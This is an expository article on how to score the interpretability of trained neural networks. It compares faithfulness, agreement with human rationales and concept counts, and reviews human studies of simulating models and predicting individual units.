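# Measuring How Interpretable a Trained Neural Network Is

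## What it means to score a model rather than an explanation method

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a trained model turns its inputs into outputs. Most of the literature on it was prompted by neural networks, which are accurate but very hard to understand. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture.

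Researchers have developed dozens of procedures for summarising what a network does, and they usually evaluate them by comparing how well they summarise a given network. They have paid less attention to comparing how easy different trained networks are to understand. This comparison would help someone choose between two equally accurate medical classifiers, or test whether a new training method makes networks easier to understand.

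### Networks, units and ablation

A neural network is made up of layers of simple calculations. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by learned weights, adds them up and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. The weights are then fixed, and the network is called "trained".

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), for example, studies a version of VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" or "airfield". The network has 13 convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, and three more layers that combine the results into one score per scene.

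A unit is a single neuron or channel in a network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A convolutional unit scans the whole picture and produces an activation at every position. These activations form a rough map of where the unit responds. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 units. One of them, unit 150, has high activations on airplanes, even though the training labels named only whole scenes, not objects such as airplanes.

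An explanation method takes a trained model and returns something a person can read, such as a heat map, a list of words or a description of a unit. Many methods return an attribution, which gives each input part or internal variable a number for its contribution to one output. For a photograph that VGG-16 classifies as a ski resort, an attribution might give +3 to the patch with the slope, +1 to the patch with the chalet and roughly 0 to the sky. One way to get such numbers, called occlusion, is to cover each patch in turn and record how far the ski-resort score falls. Another is to compute the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly.

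Ablation means removing or freezing part of an input or network to see how the output changes. Occlusion is ablation of the input. Bau and colleagues ablated units by forcing them to output zero. They first switched off the four units that matter most for recognizing ski resorts; these units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes dropped from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. With the top 20 units off, it dropped to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 scene classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. Ablation can be used to check an explanation against the network, because claiming that the snow unit matters implies that removing it will lower accuracy.

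### Three criteria

Most attempts to score models use one of three criteria. Agreement, also called plausibility, is how closely the reasons attributed to a model match the reasons people give for the same case. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. The concept count is the number of distinct concepts in a model's units or predictions, where a concept is a category people can recognise and name, such as "wheel" or "tax law". An explanation can score well on agreement but poorly on faithfulness. For example, a heat map centred on the snow in an image will match the reasons most skiers would give even if the network relied on the sky.

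Counting concepts requires a rule for when a unit matches one. The usual rule is intersection over union, or IoU, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied to units. It compares the region where the unit is highly active with the region that people have labelled with the concept:

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region)

Suppose a picture is divided into 100 squares. An airplane fills 12 of them, the unit is highly active on 8, and 5 squares are in both regions. Together the regions cover 12 + 8 − 5 = 15 squares, so the IoU is 5/15, or about 0.33. The IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect overlap.

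Real IoU scores are much lower. Unit 150 scored 0.09 for airplanes across the whole image set, but the highest possible score is also low. The 2020 study treated only the top 1% of a unit's activations as "high", so if airplanes filled 4% of all positions, even a perfect airplane unit could not score above 0.25. Unit 150, used alone as an airplane detector on a separate set of photographs, reached 85.6% balanced accuracy. *Network Dissection* counts any IoU above 0.04 as a match and scores a layer by the number of different concepts its units match.

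### Why a low score has several possible causes

None of these scores comes from the model alone. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that an attribution depends on the model, the input and the attribution method. When somebody has to read the result, it depends on the reader too. The trouble this causes for ranking models is easiest to see with invented numbers. Here are faithfulness scores, from 0 to 1, for two imaginary scene classifiers under two methods:

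| | Gradient method | Occlusion method |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Network B | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Network A is more interpretable than B when scored with gradients, but less interpretable when scored with occlusion. Averaging the scores doesn't help, since both networks come out at 0.45. A's score of 0.30 with occlusion could mean that the network computes in a tangled way or that occlusion suits it badly. For instance, a covered patch may resemble nothing in A's training data and throw off its output for unrelated reasons.

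The pattern in the table requires an interaction, where a method does relatively well on one model and relatively badly on another. Müller and colleagues found something close to this. They trained up to 100 small networks per data set, identical except for their random starting weights, and kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. For each network they ran five attribution methods and ranked the ten possible pairs of methods by how much they disagreed. If disagreement depended only on the methods, every network would give the same ranking. The rank correlation between networks averaged only about 0.65 when disagreement was measured by which input features the methods ranked highest, but it reached 0.95 on one data set when disagreement was measured by numerical distance. The size of the problem therefore also depends on how one compares two attributions.

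Explanation methods also often disagree about the same model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite earlier work that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. They trace much of this disagreement to implicit choices in the methods, such as what counts as a feature being "absent", and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

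In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2025) reports that heat maps helped users spot a model's biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. Fel considers two explanations for this. Vision models may rely on strategies unlike human ones, in which case the model has to change. Or the explanation method may need to change, because heat maps may show where the evidence is without showing what the network recognises there. The thesis pursues both possibilities, which seems right because the user results alone cannot tell them apart.

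The choice of inputs can change which concept a unit appears to encode. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, kept one scene classifier and one labelling method and changed only the collection of labelled images. Of 123 units, 60 received very different concept labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a similar effect in the language model BERT, where one neuron seems to encode a different concept on each of several text collections.

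Finally, *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that the question "is this system interpretable?" is incomplete until it specifies to whom. Some limits are fairly general across people. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to pick out an explanation's concepts in images, and the share of concepts they recognised fell from 71.7% with 8 concepts to 56.8% with 32. Other experiments ask people to predict what a unit will respond to. The audience can also be a language model, which may be able to read a formula that is too long for some people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) scores a fitted model by how often a language model, given only the fitted model's printed form, correctly answers numerical questions about its predictions.

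### Ways to compare models anyway

The most common remedy is to hold the method fixed and vary the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) does this with language models that researchers have trained to show a known quirk. The same procedure turns differences in activations into words for every model, and a second language model marks which of the top 100 words relate to the quirk. A model counts as more interpretable if the related words have a higher total probability. The comparison is well controlled, but it ranks models only by how legible they are to that one procedure.

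Using many explanation methods reduces the risk of a reversal like the one in the invented table. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) tested 23 methods, including two networks with built-in explanations. They deleted one image patch at a time and correlated the drop in the model's output with the attribution for that patch, so a score of 1 means that the attribution ranks the patches perfectly. They call one network more correctly attributable than another if most methods score higher on it, though they admit that the phrase is a little loose. By that standard, VGG-16 came out ahead of ResNet-50, ResNet-50 ahead of the transformer ViT-B/16, and shallower ResNets ahead of deeper ones. When nearly every method scores higher on the same model, the order doesn't depend on any single method. Some risk remains because seven of the 23 methods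 are variants of one technique, Integrated Gradients, so the methods are less independent than their number suggests.

It is also unclear what counts as using "the same method" on different networks. Several attribution methods work by sampling, and Müller and colleagues found that some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples or steps as others before their explanations stabilised. Identical settings would penalise those networks if the experimenter chose too few samples or steps.

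A second remedy is to run many methods and keep each model's best result, so that a model doesn't lose marks because someone picked the wrong tool for it. Hesse and colleagues did this too, and the winning method did change with the model. A version of Grad-CAM, which reads the last convolutional layer, tended to win on networks with high scores, and a version of Integrated Gradients tended to win on networks with low ones. Using either method for every model would have biased the comparison. But the best result so far is only a lower bound on the score a model could get. In the invented table, A wins on best results by 0.60 to 0.50, but a new method that scored 0.70 on B could reverse the ranking. Best-of-many scoring also favors architectures that have been popular for longer, because more methods have been built for them.

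The third remedy is to score only native explanations, which are read directly from variables the model computes with, rather than fitted after training. On the patch-deletion test, the best standard method reached 0.255 on an ordinary ResNet-50. B-cos ResNet-50, a variant whose design yields its own attributions, reached 0.314, and BagNet-33, which classifies a picture by pooling evidence from small patches, reached 0.797. BagNet-33 is less accurate, however, at 68.4% against 76.9% for the ResNet-50. The test probably also favors it somewhat, because deleting single patches presumes that patches contribute separately, and BagNet-33 is designed to work almost that way. A larger drawback of this remedy is that it can't score most networks in use, because they have no native explanation that anyone can read.

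Even careful measurement can go wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines automated scores for sparse autoencoders, add-on networks that split a model's activations into features meant to be easier to name. For one score on a small language model, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance, while the architecture being compared accounted for less than 7%. Random-network controls, which repeat a measurement on untrained weights, guard against a related error.

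### Is interpretability in the model at all?

The remedies rely on a distinction that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes between transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from the model after training. Post-hoc explanations include heat maps, verbal justifications and examples the model treats as similar, and they do not necessarily expose the mechanism. Lipton divides transparency into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution.

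Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This challenges a popular older view, quoted by Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, that decision trees and rule learners are naturally easy to interpret and neural networks are not. Comparisons between models therefore need to consider both their size and the units used to measure it. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compare models only within families, by non-zero coefficients for linear models and by nodes for trees, because coefficients and nodes have no common unit of difficulty.

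Many writers nonetheless treat interpretability as a property of the model. Sarpong and Commey define it as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) ties it to how well a given person can understand the decision process from the predictor itself. An experiment in *Network Dissection* supports this view. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the units of one layer, which later layers could exactly undo. The network's outputs stayed the same, but the number of concepts matched by its units fell by 80%. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore differ in something that looks much like interpretability.

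Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, take the opposing view that one can judge a model only through the explanations drawn from it. They treat weights and gradients as evidence that means nothing until somebody interprets how the model uses it. On this view, even reading the weights of a small linear model is an explanation, though an easy one. The rotation experiment fits this view too, because the measurement examined single units, and a method that searched for weighted combinations of units could in principle recover the same concepts from both versions of the layer.

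Interpretability looks like a property of the model that can be stated only relative to something else, just as sugar's solubility can be stated only for a given liquid and temperature. Lipton therefore has good reason to demand that every claim about interpretability fix a specific definition. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) goes further and includes the user in the definition. It requires that the model and the user agree on what each concept means, that the concepts fully determine the output, and that the model combine concepts only in ways the user can work through. A classifier might meet all three conditions for a radiologist but not for her patient, who may not understand the concepts as the model uses them.

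## Agreement with human explanations

One way to involve people in measuring interpretability is to ask them for their reasons and check whether the model's reasons match. This requires a record of people's reasons, an attribution from the model, and a formula for comparing the two.

### Collecting people's reasons

For text, annotators usually highlight the words that justify a label, and researchers call these words a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven collections of rationales into one benchmark and introduced the usual agreement measures for text. In one collection, people marked the phrases that make a film review positive or negative. Another contains full reports of medical trials, labeled by whether a treatment significantly raised or lowered some outcome.

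What annotators highlight depends on their instructions. In several of these collections, they marked enough evidence to justify the label, but not necessarily all of it. If a review contains ten complaints and the annotator stopped after three, a model that relies on the other seven will look unreasonable. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive highlights for some of the texts and hired doctors to mark the medical trials.

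For images, people click or draw on the regions that matter. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses data from two games that collect these selections. In Clicktionary, one player selects the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a second player tries to recognise the object as quickly as possible. ClickMe replaces the second player with the network VGG-16. A pixel's importance is the proportion of players who selected it. Clicktionary's importance maps are more reliable, but they cover only 200 images, compared with 196,499 for ClickMe. ClickMe players may also learn to select whatever VGG-16 recognises, which would make the maps reflect human judgement slightly less.

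People can also mark each concept in a list as relevant or irrelevant to a class. Some researchers now use a language model to do this instead. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro judge which concepts were relevant. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) similarly compares the prompt sentences that an explanation method selects with those that large language models select. These scores measure agreement with people only indirectly.

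### Scoring highlighted words

Suppose an annotator labels the sentence "The film is slow and badly acted but the music is lovely" as negative and highlights "slow", "badly" and "acted". An attribution method scores every word, so someone must choose how many of the top-scoring words count as the model's highlights. In one of its measures, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which compares language models before and after some layers are removed, takes as many words as the annotators highlighted. In this example, let the cut-off be four words and the model's top four be "slow", "film", "acted" and "lovely", in that order.

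Two words, "slow" and "acted", are in both lists. Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotator also chose, 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model's list contains, 2/3 = 0.67. Token F1 combines them:

token F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = (2 × 0.50 × 0.67) / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57

IoU-F1 compares phrases instead of words. The annotator's highlights form two phrases, "slow" and "badly acted", and the model's form four phrases of one word each. A model phrase counts as a match if its intersection over union with a human phrase is above 0.5. "Slow" matches exactly. "Acted" shares one word out of two with "badly acted", which gives exactly 0.5, so it doesn't match. One of the model's four phrases matches, so precision is 0.25, and one of the annotator's two phrases has a match, so recall is 0.50. This gives an IoU-F1 of 0.33.

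Token F1 and IoU-F1 can rank models differently. DeYoung and colleagues tested a film-review classifier that first selects some words and then classifies the review from those words alone, so its selection is a native explanation. A version trained with human highlights had a token F1 of 0.285 and an IoU-F1 of 0.124. A version trained without them had a higher token F1, 0.322, but an IoU-F1 of only 0.012, presumably because it selected scattered words.

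Attribution methods also often select scattered words. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, criticise such methods for leaving out context, such as a "not" before "good", which completely changes how "good" affects a prediction. Their own method pushes neighbouring words towards similar scores, which produces longer phrases like those people tend to mark. Changing the attribution method in this way can raise a classifier's agreement score even though the classifier stays the same.

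The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids the choice of a single cut-off by combining precision and recall at every possible cut-off in the word ranking. If "badly" comes fifth in the example, the annotator's three words are in positions 1, 3 and 5. Precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, and the average, 0.76, is a common estimate of the area.

AUPRC scores are hard to compare across data sets because the score from random guessing depends on how much people highlight. DeYoung and colleagues report scores for both random guessing and attention, the learned weights that set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, attention scored 0.525 and random guessing scored 0.074. On short commonsense questions, attention scored higher, at 0.606, but random guessing scored 0.594, so attention barely beat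 it.

### Scoring heat maps

For images, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks all n pixels or patches by importance, once for people and once for the model. If d is the difference between a patch's two ranks and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If people rank four patches 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and opposite rankings give −1.

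People don't agree perfectly with one another either. Fel and colleagues repeatedly split the ClickMe players into two random halves and found that the halves' maps correlated at 0.66 on average. They divide each network's correlation by 0.66, so a network with a raw correlation of 0.25 has an alignment score of 38%.

### Accuracy and agreement in vision networks

Fel and colleagues used this score to compare 84 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used gradients to explain every network, because gradients have no settings to tune for each one. People mostly selected the faces of animals and the useful parts of objects, such as the spade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the background.

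The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached only 38% alignment. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate of the 84 networks at 85.8%, was 22% aligned, no better than BagNet-33, which was 63% accurate. The same trade-off appeared with the Clicktionary maps, so it doesn't depend on VGG-16's part in the ClickMe game.

People tend to click near the centre of a picture, so an average of many ClickMe maps highlights the centre. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people's maps better than this average map, a control that ignores what is in the picture. Much of the agreement in these scores could therefore come from the networks' maps and people's maps both highlighting the centre.

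*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger set of networks, using smoothed gradients. Agreement first rose with accuracy and then fell steeply. It was highest for a ResNet-50 variant that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images altered to cause errors. This network's maps captured about half of the variance in people's maps. Training data and training method helped to predict agreement only among the less accurate networks.

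Linsley and colleagues conclude that accurate networks have found visual strategies unlike ours. That is plausible, but the peak may partly reflect the explanation method. Adversarial training teaches a network not to react to tiny changes in pixels, and a gradient measures that reaction, so the training may have made this network unusually well suited to gradient maps. Separately, Fel and colleagues suggest that some of the most accurate networks' gains may come from exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet.

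Existing networks also differ in many ways at once, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one difference. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept architecture, size and data fixed and varied only the training objective. Their networks learned to classify pictures, to estimate which pictures are probable, or to do a mixture of the two, set by a number α between 0 and 1. On ClickMe, as on five other comparisons with people, the best-aligned network was always trained on a mixture, often with α near 0.5. Agreement therefore depends on the training objective, not just on accuracy or size.

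Training can also target agreement directly. Fel and colleagues' neural harmonizer penalizes differences between a network's gradient map and the ClickMe map at several resolutions. It raised the alignment of a vision transformer from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. The alignment gain is expected, because the network was trained to produce human-looking gradients. A separate experiment provides better evidence. In it, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the visible share of the picture much as people's did, although its training had not targeted this.

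### Text classifiers and concept lists

The choice of attribution method has a large effect in text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, trained four classifiers to spot biased sentences in the news and compared their attributions with experts' highlights. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted word has a higher score than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one. Random guessing gives 0.5 however many words the experts mark. The methods were attention in the last layer, attention combined across all layers, and last-layer attention multiplied by its gradient:

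| | Last-layer attention | Attention across layers | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 |
| BERT-large | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 |

RoBERTa-base has the worst agreement of the four when the method combines attention across layers, and the best when it multiplies attention by the gradient. These real data show the same reversal as the invented table in the previous section. Both methods that use attention alone are close to chance, so their rankings may mean little. The experts highlighted only about 6% of the words, and scores varied greatly from sentence to sentence.

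Chen and colleagues also trained the classifiers to pay attention to the experts' words. With the attention × gradient method, agreement rose for RoBERTa-large, from 0.620 to 0.661, but fell for the other three classifiers. So training on human reasons worked much less reliably here than the harmonizer did on images.

Canizales and colleagues compared vision networks by the concepts behind their predictions. Their method erases concepts from a network's activations and looks for the smallest sets that are enough to preserve a prediction, or whose removal changes it. An explanation is fully plausible if every concept it marks as present is relevant to the class and every concept it marks as negative is irrelevant. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, generally had the largest share of plausible explanations, followed closely by ResNet-18. VGG-19 had the lowest plausibility and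 relied more often on irrelevant concepts. Even CLIP had some odd explanations, including one for ships that combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage".

VGG-19's last place is weak evidence about the network itself. The method finds concepts by using a fitted linear map to translate each network's activations into CLIP's, and Canizales and colleagues say the quality of these maps may account for the difference. CLIP has an advantage because it needs no translation. The translation also seems to have worked especially poorly for VGG-19. One of the three erasure techniques often changed VGG-19's predictions before erasing anything, so the researchers had to drop it for that network.

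### When annotators disagree

All of these scores use the human reasons as a fixed standard, even though people often highlight different words. DeYoung and colleagues scored individual annotators against reference highlights, as they would a model, and the average F1 ranged from 0.62 on the Wikipedia questions to 0.87 on a fact-checking task. A model with an F1 of 0.6 would be about as good as a person on the first task and far worse on the second.

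Disagreement is greater when the labels are a matter of judgement. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 20,000 English social media posts. Three annotators had labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. The average IoU between two people's highlights was 0.35. The highlights of two experts who marked Portuguese comments about politicians overlapped more, at 0.67.

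When annotators disagree, the usual solution is to keep the words that most of them marked. One post from the study, an attack on supporters of immigration, shows how this can affect a comparison of classifiers. The three annotators highlighted six, eight and five words, and a majority marked six words. A classifier trained on majority highlights selected exactly those six, so its token F1 against them is 1.0. A classifier trained on graded highlights, which record how many people chose each word, selected all nine words that anyone had marked, and its token F1 is 0.80. But the second annotator, who called the post offensive rather than hate speech, had also highlighted words such as "idiot" and "culture". Scored against her eight words, the first classifier gets 0.71 and the second 0.94, so which classifier agrees better with people depends on whose highlights are used as the reference.

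The formulas also give different results on these data. Across the ten versions that Muscato and colleagues tested on the English posts, IoU-F1 had a correlation of 0.78 with token F1 but only 0.01 with AUPRC. Ten versions are too few for a precise estimate, but two measures of the same property should correlate more strongly than that. In a smaller study, five people rated how plausible the highlights were for forty posts, and they often disagreed. For one sexist joke, their ratings included every value from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale.

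Dividing the score by the level of agreement among humans, as Fel and colleagues do, adjusts for noise but doesn't determine whose reasons should count. Reporting several scores is more informative. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) computes agreement separately for each demographic group, which shows when one group's score is poor even if the average is good, and checks the result with two attribution methods.

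### The watermark objection

Better data and better formulas would still leave a more basic problem. Imagine a classifier trained on photographs in which every ship picture came from the same agency and had the agency's watermark in the corner. The classifier labels a picture "ship" if the watermark is there and "not a ship" otherwise. The objection then runs as follows:

1. A model is easy to understand if a person can quickly learn how it works and then use that knowledge to work out its outputs.
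2. The watermark classifier is easy to understand in this sense, since anyone who knows the rule only has to check the corner.
3. People who mark what makes a picture a ship will mark the hull or the masts and not the corner, so an accurate heat map of the classifier will have no overlap with theirs.
4. Therefore, a model can be very easy to understand and have the lowest possible agreement.

Conversely, a network might base its decision on the hull through a computation that nobody can follow and still get an excellent agreement score. Agreement measures whether a model's reasons are good, or at least ones people would give, not whether anyone can understand them. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, treats a low token F1 as a sign that explanations are less interpretable, but the watermark classifier is a counterexample.

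Someone who knows the watermark rule can see exactly why it worked in training and when it will fail. This answers the objection to the first premise that understanding a ship classifier includes seeing why its rule picks out ships. She lacks a reason to trust the rule, but that is a complaint about the rule's quality. Real networks are rarely so simple. Linsley and colleagues report that vision transformers often rely on watermarks and backgrounds as part of a mixture of features. This makes such networks harder to understand than the imaginary one, but the measure is still flawed, because their agreement scores would fall whether the mixture was simple or complicated.

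A high score also doesn't prove that the model used the reasons in the explanation, so DeYoung and colleagues measure that separately by deleting words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* notes that human annotations often reflect people's prior beliefs rather than how the model works.

Defenders of agreement can reply that familiar reasons are easier to follow and to check. A radiologist who reads that a network relied on the edge of a lesion already knows what such edges look like and when they mislead, so she can spot a mistake quickly. If the network relied on a faint texture that has no name, she would have to learn this from scratch. Fel and colleagues appear to have something like this in mind when they suggest that more human-like networks would solve problems of predictability and interpretability. Their experiments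 compare which parts of an image people and networks rely on, and how well both recognise partly hidden objects, but don't test whether people understand harmonized networks better than ordinary ones.

The reply is probably right about the faint texture, but it doesn't apply to the watermark. People know what a watermark is and can quickly check for one, even though it is a bad reason for calling something a ship. An explanation is easy to follow when people recognise its parts, and the concept count comes closer to measuring this than agreement does.

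Familiar reasons can even make people worse at checking a network. A heat map shows only where the evidence is, so people who see one centred on a ship's hull may assume that the network recognises the hull's shape, when it may be responding to the texture of painted steel. Because the map looks right, they have little reason to investigate further.

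## How well people can predict the model and its units

As the watermark classifier shows, people can predict a model without agreeing with its reasons. Experimenters can test prediction directly by showing people a model, or an explanation of part of it, and comparing their guesses with what the model does. Some experimenters ask people to predict the whole model's output, and others a single unit's activation.

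### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested what Lipton calls simulatability by giving people a model and an input and asking them to work out the output. They also tested "what if" prediction by asking people who had already worked through one input what the model would output if that input changed slightly. A defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model might need both skills, to check the score and to argue how it would change if one fact were different.

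The participants were 1,000 people recruited online. Each worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network. All the models gave yes-or-no answers about artificial data with two to five input numbers. The tree was a flow chart, and the other two models were worksheets with a blank for each multiplication and sum. For the "what if" question, people could see their earlier calculation but had no blanks for a new one. Guessing would give 50% on either question. These are the shares of correct answers among the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best:

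| | Simulation | "What if" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for neural networks was not significantly different from guessing. People could follow the network's worksheet a little better than chance, but they learned almost nothing from it about how the network's output depends on its input. Anyone who can multiply and add can fill in a worksheet, so "what if" prediction is the better test of understanding.

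Slack and colleagues used the operation count, the number of arithmetic steps and yes-or-no checks a model performs on one input, to estimate difficulty without a user study. Each branching point in a decision tree takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. The end of the path takes two more. An input that passes five branching points therefore needs 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 operations, and one that passes ten needs 32.

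People took longer as the operation count rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. Their accuracy clearly fell with the operation count only for decision trees. The counts for logistic regressions and neural networks each covered a narrow range, and the two ranges didn't overlap, so it is unclear whether people did worse on the networks because they involve more operations or are harder to follow for some other reason.

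Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than about 100 operations. ResNet uses 10 billion operations per picture, which would take a person more than 300 years at one per second. Nobody can work through any widely used image classifier by hand, so simulatability in this literal sense can't help anyone choose between them.

The operation count also assumes that each step is equally hard for everyone. *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (Lalor and Guo, 2022) proposes a cognitive complexity score that depends on what the reader already knows. For example, someone who has learned the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, can treat it as one step instead of following every multiplication and addition.

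Lalor and Guo call their score formative because it consists of things that make an algorithm hard to understand, and they call accuracy in a user study reflective because it results from that difficulty. Formative scores are easy to compute, but they need checking against reflective ones. The operation count showed no clear relation to accuracy for two of the three kinds of model, even though it seems a sensible measure of difficulty.

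### The same predictions presented differently

How well people predict a model also depends on what they can see of it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), a total of 3,800 people across four experiments estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms. Participants saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the model's prediction. With one exception, both versions of the model predicted the same rounded price for each test apartment.

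In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who could see the workings of the eight-feature model did worse than even people who saw no workings. Showing people more of a model can therefore make it harder to predict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a latent property, which researchers can only infer from how people perform on tasks.

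Being able to predict the model didn't make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple, visible model followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the complex, hidden one, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted far too high a price because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see this rule stayed closer to the mistaken prediction than people who couldn't.

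The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, the difference between visible and hidden models essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out unusual apartments. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) similarly found no evidence that the number of features affects people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models. Simulation still seems a fair test of understanding, since someone can understand a pricing rule and fail to notice that an apartment has a third bathroom. But success at simulation is a poor predictor of whether that understanding will improve decisions.

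### Predicting a single unit

Large networks are too big for a person to simulate, but people may still be able to predict how their parts behave. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people can do this for individual units.

For example, in a trial for a unit that responds to airplanes, the right side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly, all containing airplanes. The left side shows nine that activate it very weakly, perhaps photographs of dogs and food. Between them are two new photographs, called query images, one of which activates the unit strongly and the other weakly. The participant picks the one that she thinks activates the unit more strongly and rates her confidence from 1 to 3. Nobody tells her what the unit responds to, but the choice is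 easy if she notices the airplanes on the right and one query image contains an airplane. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and a model's score is the average over its tested units.

The experiment covered 767 units from nine vision models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. About 30 people saw each unit. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, an older network with 6.8 million learned numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million labelled photographs and others from 400 million captioned pictures.

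People scored about 80% on every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer both scored below GoogLeNet, although there was reason to expect larger models to do better. In a network with few units, each unit may have to respond to several unrelated things, whereas a larger network can have a separate unit for each. Scores also had no visible relation to how closely a model's classifications resembled people's.

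Another version of the experiment used synthetic reference images, computed to activate the unit as strongly or as weakly as possible. These images helped people less than photographs did for every model tested with both. A unit's score therefore depends partly on the kind of explanation people see.

The 80% figure overstates how well people understand the units, because the query images came from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme query images. Accuracy fell steeply, even when the strong query image still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. With synthetic reference images, accuracy fell almost to chance. Some, but not all, of the units that were easy to predict at the extremes became hard to predict.

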